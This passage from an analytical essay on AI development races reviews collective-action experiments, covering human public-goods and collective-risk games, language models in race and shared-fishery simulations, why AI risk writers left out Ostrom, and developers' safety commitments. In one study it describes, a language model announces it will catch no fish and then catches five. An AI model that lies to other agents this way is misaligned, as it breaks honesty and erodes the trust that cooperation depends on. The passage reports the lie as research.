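| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players gave all 20 tokens in the last round when they could punish each other, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round when they could not. The high contributions with punishment are hard to reconcile with the theory that cooperation must unravel when everyone knows which round is the last. Players who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the rest of their group received 6.8 punishment points on average, losing about two-thirds of their earnings for that round.

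Without punishment, contributions usually decline, and this can happen even if most people aren't selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people who cooperate if others do but want to contribute slightly less than them. If each player gave 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that started at 10 tokens would fall below 4 by the tenth round. AI developers willing to cooperate could likewise drift into racing if each were slightly less careful than it believed its rivals to be.

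### Cities where punishment failed

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar game played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Players could pay one token to take three away from another player. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, but the amount of such punishment varied enormously between cities. This amount made a big difference to contributions, as shown here for four of the cities.

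| City | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Allowing punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. The more a city's students punished cooperators, the less they contributed on average, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

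Revenge is a likely reason for punishing cooperators. Players never learned who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was one of the big contributors and retaliate in the next round. Students punished cooperators more in countries with a weaker rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Sixteen groups of students can't show which of these differences matters, or whether something else explains both. But the results are evidence against the idea that private penalties can easily replace courts. Rival governments have no court above them and a strong habit of retaliation, so they might behave more like the players in Athens than those in Boston.

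A later review, *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (2013) by Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange, combined 83 studies with 7,361 participants. It found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies where people trust each other than in low-trust societies, which seem to need it most.

### A resource that grows back

Players in these games choose one number per round, and everyone can see what a low or high number means. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Marco Janssen and colleagues, 2010) made the choices less clear-cut. Groups of five moved figures around a screen to collect tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens grew near existing ones, so a group that held back at first could collect about 665 in four minutes, while a group that took everything right away got few more than the 210 available at the start.

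The 165 participants, in 33 groups, played three periods under one set of rules and three under another. Groups that began without communication or punishment cleared the screen of tokens in about 90 seconds. Letting players send each other text messages before a period raised a group's harvest by about 92 tokens, from a base of roughly 300. A common plan was to collect nothing for a set time so that the tokens could multiply. Letting players punish each other made almost no difference to the harvest, and they had to pay to do it.

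Janssen and colleagues suggest that a player who lost two tokens as a punishment could not tell whether the offence was moving too fast, taking too many tokens or taking them from the wrong place. Players slowed down after a penalty if they could talk to each other, but otherwise carried on as before. A penalty on an AI developer could be just as hard to interpret if it followed a release that involved dozens of decisions about testing and security.

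Groups that started with talk alone did not earn significantly less after they lost the chance to talk, but groups that had both talked and punished did. The researchers think punishment may have weakened those groups' agreements.

Later experiments mostly support this account. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) found that punishment did not raise cooperation in a common-pool game with nonlinear payoffs, whether or not participants could communicate, whereas informal agreements worked much better. *Covenants before the swords* (2020) examined groups whose members gained different amounts from cooperation. Talking first greatly reduced punishment, but groups that had punished first were less likely to reach an agreement. Most agreements favoured equality, even though the groups could have earned considerably more with unequal contributions.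 AI companies and states also differ in what they would gain from a slowdown, so they might settle for equal cuts when a different division would leave everyone better off.

### A target with a disaster behind it

In the experiments described so far, each extra token taken from the resource does a little more harm. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested what happens when the harm comes all at once. Students in groups of six each received €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gave at least €120 in total, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

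A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 if the group succeeds.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Average kept by someone who gives nothing in a failing group | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 out of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 out of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 out of 10 |

The players gave more when the risk was higher, much as Roussel and colleagues' states pause if losing control is harmful enough. With a 10% risk, players could expect to keep more by giving nothing, so failing to reach the target was not a mistake. But with a 90% risk, half the groups failed, although every member would have been far better off if the group had succeeded. Each player had to trust the others to contribute the rest of the target, as in a stag hunt.

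In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what players knew about the disaster. Groups of ten could propose a target and make non-binding pledges before contributing. When they knew how much they had to give to avoid the disaster, most groups gave enough. They did about as well when they knew this amount but not how large the loss would be. When they knew the size of the loss but not how much they had to give, cooperation collapsed.

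### Why the location matters more than the size

A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose ten players have €40 each, can give up to €20, and each lose €25 if the group's total is below a threshold. If the threshold is €100 and each player gives €10, anyone who gives €1 less saves that euro but loses €25, so nobody has a reason to hold back. If the loss could instead be anything between €15 and €35, averaging €25, the players face the same choice.

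Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between €50 and €150. Once the group has given €50, each extra euro lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 25 cents to the person who gives it and €2.50 to the group. Every player would rather leave the giving to others, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. If all gave €15, they would be safe and keep €25 each, but if they all follow their own interest, they give nothing and end up with €15 each.

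In general, let *L* be each player's loss, *n* the number of players and *W* the width of the range in which the threshold might lie. One more euro contributed is worth *L*/*W* to the giver and *nL*/*W* to the group. Players can sustain full cooperation without a penalty only if *W* is smaller than *L*.

| Where the threshold could be | What one more euro is worth to the giver | Can full cooperation last? |
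|---|---|---|
| €90 to €110 | €1.25 | Yes |
| €75 to €125 | €0.50 | No |
| €50 to €150 | €0.25 | No |

Halving the uncertainty from €100 to €50 doubles the value of giving but still leaves it too low. Barrett and Dannenberg tested different ranges in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) and found a similar dividing line. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow, and almost never did when it was wide. Better information might therefore do little for cooperation until it narrows the range enough to cross that line.

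Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of AI, and estimates differ widely. A developer could accept that losing control would be a catastrophe and still reason that one more training run is unlikely to cause it. Its rivals can reason the same way. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down when the danger is great enough, but they know exactly where the safety threshold is.

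One possible remedy is to convince developers that the catastrophe would be even worse. In the example, though, each player's loss would have to exceed €100 before giving made sense with the widest range. A much smaller fine, just over 75 cents for each euro withheld, would be enough. Developers could also agree on a line, such as a test result at which everyone stops, and attach a penalty to crossing it. Everyone would then know where the line was, though it might be in the wrong place.

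### From students to companies and states

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment earned about $34 for two hours. Someone who gives up a few dollars to punish a free rider might not give up three months' revenue. Students also decide for themselves, while a chief executive answers to investors who may never have met the rival's staff. Players who lose money in the laboratory can usually keep playing, but a company that falls behind may have to leave the race, and that pressure drives Alexander's trap.

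Talking was the most reliable remedy in these experiments, but it may also be harder for companies. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), a review by Balliet, found that talking had a large positive effect on cooperation, and a stronger one face to face than in writing. Five or six chief executives can easily meet in person, but competition law makes it risky for them to discuss slowing down, and their successors would have to keep any promises they made.

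Results that depend on goodwill or anger are the hardest to generalize to companies and states. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiments, students in different cities contributed from 29% to 90% of their tokens under identical rules, so results from one city may not predict even how students in another will behave. The failure to cooperate when the threshold is uncertain is more likely to apply to companies, because purely self-interested players would be expected to fail in the same way, and companies have at least as much reason as students to act out of self-interest. Repeated dealings could still lead developers to cooperate, provided they notice a rival speeding up before any of them crosses the threshold.

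## Experiments on AI races with people and language models

Players in the laboratory games described so far shared a resource or a target, and nobody could come first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a prize for coming first. They paired people online and asked each to act as a company in a technological race, choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round.

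### The rules and the payoffs

A safe choice moves a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Players also earn points each round, listed with their own choice on the left.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, there is a 20% chance that the race ends, so races last nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each.

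Unsafe choices increase a player's risk of a setback. A player who is unsafe in every round reaches the maximum risk, and one who is unsafe half the time reaches half of it. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer the setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. A loser keeps the points earned in each round.

A single round is a deadlock. Being unsafe pays more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn 2 points each while two safe players earn 1, so neither has any reason to want an agreement. Over the whole race, the setback can take away the prize as well. Two players who are always safe tie, and each expects

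50 + 9 × 1 = 59

Two players who are always unsafe also tie. If the maximum risk is *r*, each expects

(1 − *r*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *r*)

Racing brings each player 9 extra points but puts all 68 of their points at risk. Mutual safety is therefore better only if *r* is above 9/68, or about 13%. Above that level, the race can be a social dilemma, because the choice that earns more points in every round can leave both players worse off at the end.

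The table shows what a player expects from sticking to one choice throughout. Nobody played at 30%.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 5.4 | 47.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Stag hunt |

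The race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, and none of the three levels in the experiment fell in that range. But players can change their choice each round, which can make an unsafe step tempting even outside that range. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who takes one unsafe step against an always-safe rival wins by half a step, with only a 10% chance of a setback. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 if both players always choose safely.

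A player can also earn more by losing the race. One who starts safe and then copies an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind, never faces the setback, and earns 16.6 points in nine rounds. Playing unsafe from the start would earn an average of 6.8 points at the highest risk.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Players could see their rival's past choices, progress and accumulated risk, but could not talk to each other.

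From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. At a maximum risk of 90%, a winner who chose the unsafe option 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything. The data did not support the researchers' advance predictions that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, or that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they were unsafe.

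They added the 10% level after seeing the early results. It produced more unsafe play than the other two levels, but the difference is only just significant, and it isn't significant in an analysis that accounts for pairing and the players' backgrounds. The groups also differed in other ways. For instance, South Africans made up 69% of the players at the 10% level but 23% at the 60% level.

A rival's last move predicted behaviour much better. Among players who had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the rival had just been unsafe than if the rival had also been safe. That would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to roughly 65%. This looks like the conditional cooperation in public-goods games, though the researchers warn that the whole history of a race shapes both players' moves, so the figure does not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

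The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step further ahead they were, so trailing players took more risks. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and stops being significant if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. Adding up the published coefficients also suggests that the pattern reverses after a player's own unsafe move, when players who are ahead are slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The experiment gives some reason to worry about developers that fall behind, but it doesn't establish that trailing makes people reckless.

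It also doesn't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. Every player had a rival, and unsafe choices earned more per round anyway, so players without one might have taken many of the same risks.

The stakes were also small. The 100-point prize was worth £2, and a setback cost players their earnings from the race but not their own money. No regulator could inspect or fine them, and no third party could be hurt. The lack of harm to third parties matters most for AI, because a setback in this game harms only a player who took the risk and finished first or tied. If a disaster hit everyone, staying half a step behind would not protect a player.

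### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the two-player race with seven language models, each playing against itself. They compared the first five rounds with the human data and looked for the information that best predicted each model's unsafe choices.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of an unsafe choice |
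|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind, but a weak guide |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices followed no clear pattern, whereas people responded to their rivals. Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This policy is sensible for two identical players because they earn slightly more by racing at 10% and far more by holding back at 90%.

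People also differed from each other much more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns. Human races fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe ones. A simple classifier correctly labelled 97% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's races but only 33% of the human ones, because human play overlapped with that of several models.

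In the models that Pham and colleagues tested with six descriptions of a company executive's attitude to risk, switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk, measured before the race, made little difference to how they played. A model's choices in this game are therefore weak evidence of what a real executive would do, and they may reflect the prompt more than any lasting tendency in the model.

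It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It was right 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 37% when reconstructing the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. The seven models may have understood the game better, but their moves alone are not enough to establish this.

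Two of the smaller models also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its choices, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%, so adding companies had no consistent effect. The comparison is hard to interpret because the payoffs changed too. In the larger races, the companies divide 4 points a round in proportion to their speed, and a safe company loses 1 point for its caution. With *n* companies, they do better by all being safe than by all racing only if the maximum risk is above 9*n*/136. This threshold is 13% for two companies and 33% for five, because each company has a smaller share of the prize to lose but still loses 1 point for being safe.

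GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it led (20%), but this reversed when the prompt described a bolder executive. A company that has taken more risks is more likely to be in the lead, which could explain the reversal. Position had little effect on GPT-5.4-nano's risk-taking.

### Models that share a lake

The race experiments leave out talk and rule-making, but researchers have studied both in groups of language models that share a resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim, in which five copies of a model fish the same lake for twelve months. The fish left after each month's fishing double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. The copies choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

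Five fishers can take 10 tons each a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons and then 40, and the lake is empty in the third month. GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen models, kept the lake and two similar resources going for the full year in 53% of runs, while most models failed in every run.

Many of these failures look more like bad forecasting than greed. When a model chose a catch without a group discussion, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Reminding the models what would happen if everyone took too much made the resource last four months longer on average. Such a reminder would not help Hardin's herdsmen, who already know they are ruining the pasture.

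Newer models can keep a shared resource from running out, at least in an easier game than GovSim. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared pool of $120 that grew back in a similar way. When all four had equal power, GPT-5 and o3 kept the pool going for twelve rounds in every run. But the older GPT-4o did too, despite having failed in almost half of its GovSim runs, so the results don't show that newer models are better at sharing.

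Borah then made one copy a "king" who moved last and could take everything left in the pool. Taking $3 gave the king 1 point and reduced its own share of the remaining pool by only 0.75, but reduced the other three shares by a total of 2.25. GPT-5's pool now collapsed in every run, after about four rounds on average. GPT-4o's pool still lasted in all five runs, and in one that Borah describes, the king took little until the final round. A resource that survives among equals may therefore collapse once one user can take as much as it likes. The same could happen if one AI developer pulled far ahead of the others.

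Communication helps only if the players can believe each other. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch no fish and then caught five. The total catch stayed below the limit of nine, so the lie did not damage the lake, but lies like this give other players less reason to trust later announcements.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five models in a collective-risk game similar to the one Milinski's students played. The table shows how much of the best possible payoff each model lost.

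| Model | No risk of catastrophe | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 10% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 47% | 89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 94% | 68% | 91% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite split the cost equally almost every time, even when there was no catastrophe to prevent. Equal splitting worked perfectly at high risk, but only because it happened to suit that situation. The students, by contrast, gave more when the risk was higher.

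In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. This comes closest to Ostrom's self-governing groups, because an approved law takes effect automatically. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, though the gain is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

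Rehm also shrank the lake until it could feed only four of the five members. Self-government then hardly helped, raising the share of groups that avoided starvation from zero to 2.5%. Members often proposed expelling somebody, but across all the lakes they passed only 1.6% of such laws when the preview named the victim. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly because the group could then support all five members. Parties to an AI slowdown might likewise agree more easily if they had a fund to compensate those who lost most, as some long-lasting cartels did.

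The groups in these studies had five members or fewer. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users. Each user ran an AI assistant with either a cooperative or a selfish strategy and tended to copy users who were doing better. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and most of the possible gains disappeared. The simulation is closer to Alexander's selection problem than to a race between five or six developers.

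In one public-goods game, a user who switches to a selfish assistant gains 0.5 points a round in a group of four and 0.97 points a round in a group of 64.

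## The written record: did AI risk writers ignore Ostrom, and why?

Alexander wrote in 2014 that only a Gardener over the whole universe could stop competition from eroding human values. Ostrom had published *Governing the Commons* 24 years earlier, and in 2009 she had won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on how groups govern shared resources. The references cited by writers on AI risk offer a partial test of whether they took the problem from Hardin and overlooked Ostrom's answer. A missing citation doesn't prove that an author had never heard of her, but an author who relied on her cases would normally name her.

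### Who cites whom

The table covers seven texts, six of which have already come up. The seventh is *AI Governance* (2018), in which Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a research agenda for a new field. One of the four dangers he lists is "systematic value erosion from competition", which is the same problem as Alexander's trap.

| Text | Hardin | Olson | Schelling | Ostrom | How much the search covered |
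|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | No | No | No | No | All |
| Alexander, 2014 | No | No | Only in the term "Schelling points" | No | Nearly all |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Open | Open | Open | Open | None |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Open | Open | Open | Open | None |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Not in the opening | Not in the opening | Not in the opening | Not in the opening | About the first seventh |
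| Askell and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | Two books | No | All, with references |
| *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 | Open | Open | Open | Open | None |

We can therefore draw a firm conclusion about three texts, but little or none about the other four. None of the three mentions Ostrom, but none mentions Hardin or Olson either, so their authors did not draw on Hardin and Olson while ignoring Ostrom. They mostly worked the problem out again from game theory, and Schelling, a game theorist, is the only one of the four theorists they mention.

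Armstrong and colleagues may have added a citation of Hardin later. The references in the 2016 *AI & Society* version include a title that begins "The Tragedy", which is probably his essay.

Askell and colleagues came closest to Ostrom's work. They cite *Managing Local Commons*, a 1993 article by the economist Paul Seabright, for the point that repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make it more like a stag hunt. Ostrom and Roy Gardner wrote the article just before it in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, about farmers who run their own irrigation systems.

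### Sustrik's lawyers and accountants

The programmer Martin Sustrik introduced Ostrom's work to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, in a 2018 post titled *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons*. He thought Yudkowsky's book explained well how a hospital system can get stuck with a harmful baby formula, but he complained that it advises readers to notice the mistake and buy the better formula abroad themselves, which leaves the hospitals unchanged. Sustrik wanted evidence about people who had changed the system, and he found it in Ostrom's *Governing the Commons*.

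Sustrik joked that Alexander makes it sound as if solving a coordination problem takes a black goat and an exorcist. After reading Ostrom, he thought it looked more like hiring "a couple of lawyers and an accountant". The West Basin water users' court case cost $2.50 a year per acre-foot of water rights when spread over 50 years, as the cost of a dam would be. Sustrik liked the idea of treating a set of rules as infrastructure, with the advantage that another basin can copy the design.

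He also learned from Ostrom to distrust general solutions. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, fishers launch their nets from two sites on one beach, less than a mile apart, and have different rules for each. The harbour side brings the biggest catches, but the rocky side is more reliable when fish are scarce. The first catch of the morning is usually the largest and fetches the best price. A simple rota would therefore treat some fishers unfairly. Sustrik compares rules like these to Friedrich Hayek's view of markets, because they incorporate details that no central planner would know.

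Two of his suggestions go beyond the book. A small fine may let villagers test the system at little cost, since one who gets caught learns that other cheats probably get caught too. The arguments people have while writing their rules may also matter as much as the rules, because everyone finds out what the others know and will accept. He asked for experiments on this. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's experiment offers some support, but the groups that chose their own fines had also talked, so it can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of choosing the fines.

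Sustrik gets Ostrom's seventh design principle wrong. He lists it as "no external meddling", for example by the government. Her principle is that governments should recognise the users' right to organise, so someone who knew only his list might wrongly think she wanted the state to stay away.

LessWrong's moderators curated Sustrik's post, picking it out for readers' attention. In the forum's later review of its 2018 posts, the person who nominated it called it fascinating and said it added concrete detail to Yudkowsky's framework. So Ostrom's work was known among people who worried about AI. But Sustrik didn't write about AI, so his readers had to connect Ostrom's work to it themselves.

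### The 2021 primer

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum complained that the growing literature on AI races rested too little on the wider social science of collective action. This is close to the charge that AI risk writers neglected Ostrom, though it concerns a whole body of research and not only her work. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarises a primer the two wrote on the subject.

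The primer distinguishes situations where acting for the common good also serves each person's interest from those where it doesn't. It then covers three kinds of solution: government regulation, private markets and communities that organise themselves. Alexander had looked to a single ruler and many economists would look to property rights, so the third kind, which Ostrom studied, is usually left out.

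These two counter-examples show that "AI risk writers ignored Ostrom" is too strong. But at least three influential texts on competition and AI left her out, including the one that gave the trap its popular name.

### Reasons the authors gave and reasons one has to guess

None of those three texts explains why it leaves out Ostrom, so every explanation involves some guessing, though some have more evidence behind them than others.

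Alexander tells his readers what he has read. He draws on Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, several political bloggers, Rudyard Kipling and H. P. Lovecraft. He also cites John Moes, a historian who argued that ancient slave owners often paid wages because whipping people was a poor way to get skilled work out of them. So Alexander did use academic research, but none of it was about shared resources. The 2013 paper by Armstrong and colleagues has seven references, six on AI and one on information that does harm when it spreads.

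Soon after Alexander's essay came out, Armstrong wrote in *Moloch* that his institute might start a research project on the subject, and asked readers for ideas. He wanted a more respectable name for it, such as "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors", but searching a library catalogue for that phrase would not have turned up Ostrom's work.

Reading habits could explain how Alexander missed Ostrom, but reading her might not have changed his mind. He already considers institutions smaller than a government, including guilds, gentlemen's agreements, religions, friendships and criminal organisations. He objects that the people inside them compete for jobs and status, so these institutions can fall into traps of their own. He sees a trade-off between tyranny and failing to coordinate, and finds some merit in monarchy because a monarch has supposedly won every competition already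 and has no incentives to distort his choices.

Ostrom describes cases that help answer this. Some irrigation groups in the Philippines pay their officials with plots of land at the far end of the canal, where the water arrives last. The officials have incentives like everyone else, but their plots give them a reason to get water to the whole system. Monarchs have incentives too, since they need their generals to stay loyal.

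Alexander did look at smaller institutions and gave a reason for moving on, so it would be a guess to say that hope for a singleton kept him from pursuing them. That explanation doesn't fit Askell and colleagues at all, since they want companies to cooperate with each other and never propose a single ruler.

Another possible reason is that Ostrom's villagers learned from their mistakes, while an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn. Askell and colleagues make similar points about markets and cooperation in general. They warn against waiting for failures to reveal which systems are unsafe if a failure could be irreversible, and they note that very rapid progress could make responsible development more like a game that companies play only once. But they also think that modeling a race as a one-off game tends to make it look harder to solve than it is.

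None of the three texts says that Ostrom's findings apply only to small, local resources, so there is no evidence that the writers left her out for that reason. Someone defending the omission would probably make this argument first, and Ostrom's own caution about global commons would support it.

Alexander writes that he used a demon's name because imagining the system as an agent brings out how far it is from being one. The name caught on, but giving fish farms, arms races and cancer the same name may also lead people to look for one cure, when even the two ends of a beach at Mawelle need different rules. The only evidence that the name had this effect is Sustrik's exorcist joke, which shows one reader reacting to the essay's tone.

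AI risk writers knew the part of political science that deals with war and treaties, so the charge that they knew little political science is wrong as it stands. Dafoe is a political scientist, and he thanks Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager, who all study international relations. Askell and colleagues also thank Trager, and cite Andrew Kydd's book on trust between states. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, another research agenda, cites Hardin for the phrase "tragedy of the commons", but on conflicts between states it cites Glenn Snyder and Robert Jervis, who applied games like chicken to international politics. These writers seem to have had much less contact with the part of political science that deals with shared resources such as forests and canals. Even Sustrik introduced Ostrom as an economist, though she trained as a political scientist.

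### Whether it was a mistake

Whether a text could reasonably leave Ostrom out depends on what it claims. Armstrong and colleagues solve a model of a single race, and they assume the teams have no way to make rules. Ostrom's studies of villages might lead a reader to question that assumption, but they wouldn't change the algebra, so leaving her out was reasonable.

The criticism applies more strongly to Alexander. He says there is only one way out of the trap, yet he illustrates it with farmers who share a lake, the kind of problem Ostrom studied. His lake has a thousand farms, and about as many farmers at Castellón shared their water using guards and small fines, without a Gardener.

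Alexander's best defence is that his conclusion rests on the copied workers and overwhelmingly powerful AI that he expects later. If so, Ostrom's cases don't bear on it, because no village water court had to deal with a farmer who could defeat the whole valley. He could have conceded the fish-farm example and kept his worry about superintelligence.

Sustrik goes too far in the other direction. He points out that commons problems are a "strict subset" of the bad equilibria Yudkowsky describes, sees no reason why they should be easier than the rest, and suggests that there may be a way out of all of these equilibria. But many commons are easier, because users can often watch each other and the damage usually builds up slowly enough for them to change course. The successes Ostrom documented show that people can sometimes escape without a ruler, but not that they always can.

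By leaving out Ostrom, Askell and colleagues mostly missed evidence. They already recommend more openness to outside scrutiny and stronger penalties for carelessness. They also compare two schemes in which an industry regulates itself. Responsible Care, in the American chemical industry, has a weaker reputation than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. They suggest that the nuclear scheme may do better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions. A court similarly backed the agreement among West Basin's users. The paper ends with questions for future research, including what lessons history holds for collective-action problems like these. Ostrom had spent decades collecting such lessons, some from cities and water companies.

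### Neglect in other fields

Economists had overlooked her too. When Ostrom won the Nobel prize, Steven Levitt wrote on the Freakonomics blog that he had needed to look her up, and that he doubted one in five academic economists could have said who she was. Hardin had likewise missed Gordon's work on fisheries.

Political theorists proposed a single ruler as the solution to shared problems long before Ostrom's book, and Alexander's Gardener is a more powerful version of that ruler. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people can't rely on each other's promises without a sovereign to enforce them. In 1973 the political theorist William Ophuls applied this argument to the environment, concluding from the tragedy of the commons that only a government with strong powers of coercion could prevent ruin. Ostrom quotes him in her first chapter as an example of the view she wanted to test.

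Armstrong and colleagues didn't need Ostrom's irrigation studies for their model, and a theorist who asks what makes a government legitimate may not need them either. A theorist who says that agreements always fail without a sovereign has less reason to leave them out, and so does Alexander, who was writing five years after the prize had made Ostrom easy to find.

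## What AI developers have done: commitments, pauses and defections

Alexander, the theorists of repeated games and Ostrom give reasons to expect different behavior from AI developers, and the developers' conduct since 2023 offers a first test. If the AI race is a multipolar trap, restraint that puts a developer at a disadvantage should not last, because the developer falls behind until it abandons the restraint or becomes irrelevant. If the race works like a repeated game, developers should hold back when their rivals do and speed up when they don't. Ostrom's long-lasting groups suggest that monitoring and small sanctions come first and trust grows out of them.

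A company whose models break into other people's computers has good reason to stop and fix them even if it has no rivals. A pause after a company's own accident is therefore weak evidence about whether competitors can hold back together. A company provides stronger evidence when it gives something up before anything has gone wrong, or offers to do so if the others will. It also matters who could check that the company kept its word, and what happened if it didn't.

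### Promises without penalties

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangers before release, to let outsiders do some of the testing, and to guard unreleased models against theft. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries each promised to publish a framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

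The Seoul promise could have required companies to give up a lot, since it covered development as well as release. But each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had reached that threshold, and nobody had agreed on a penalty. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework, promised a final version by May 2025 and missed the deadline, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out. xAI published the final version that August and suffered little from the delay except some bad press.

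These promises did not depend on what rivals did. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had proposed that developers pause together. Each would test its models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model failed, its developer would pause and the others would pause related work too, so that the developer wouldn't fall behind for having tested.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a modest form of mutual inspection. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on the same day. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models to be as well aligned as its own or better, and two others to behave worryingly when people tried to misuse them. Publishing the favourable finding suggests that Anthropic was not only trying to embarrass its rival. Shortly after the testing,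 Anthropic withdrew the special access it had given OpenAI, following a dispute over terms of use. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that both companies say the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests.

The exchange is a good example of the cooperation expected in repeated games, since it was small, simultaneous and matched. The companies also risked little, because they tested models that were already on the market and neither learned how fast the other was building its next one.

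### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

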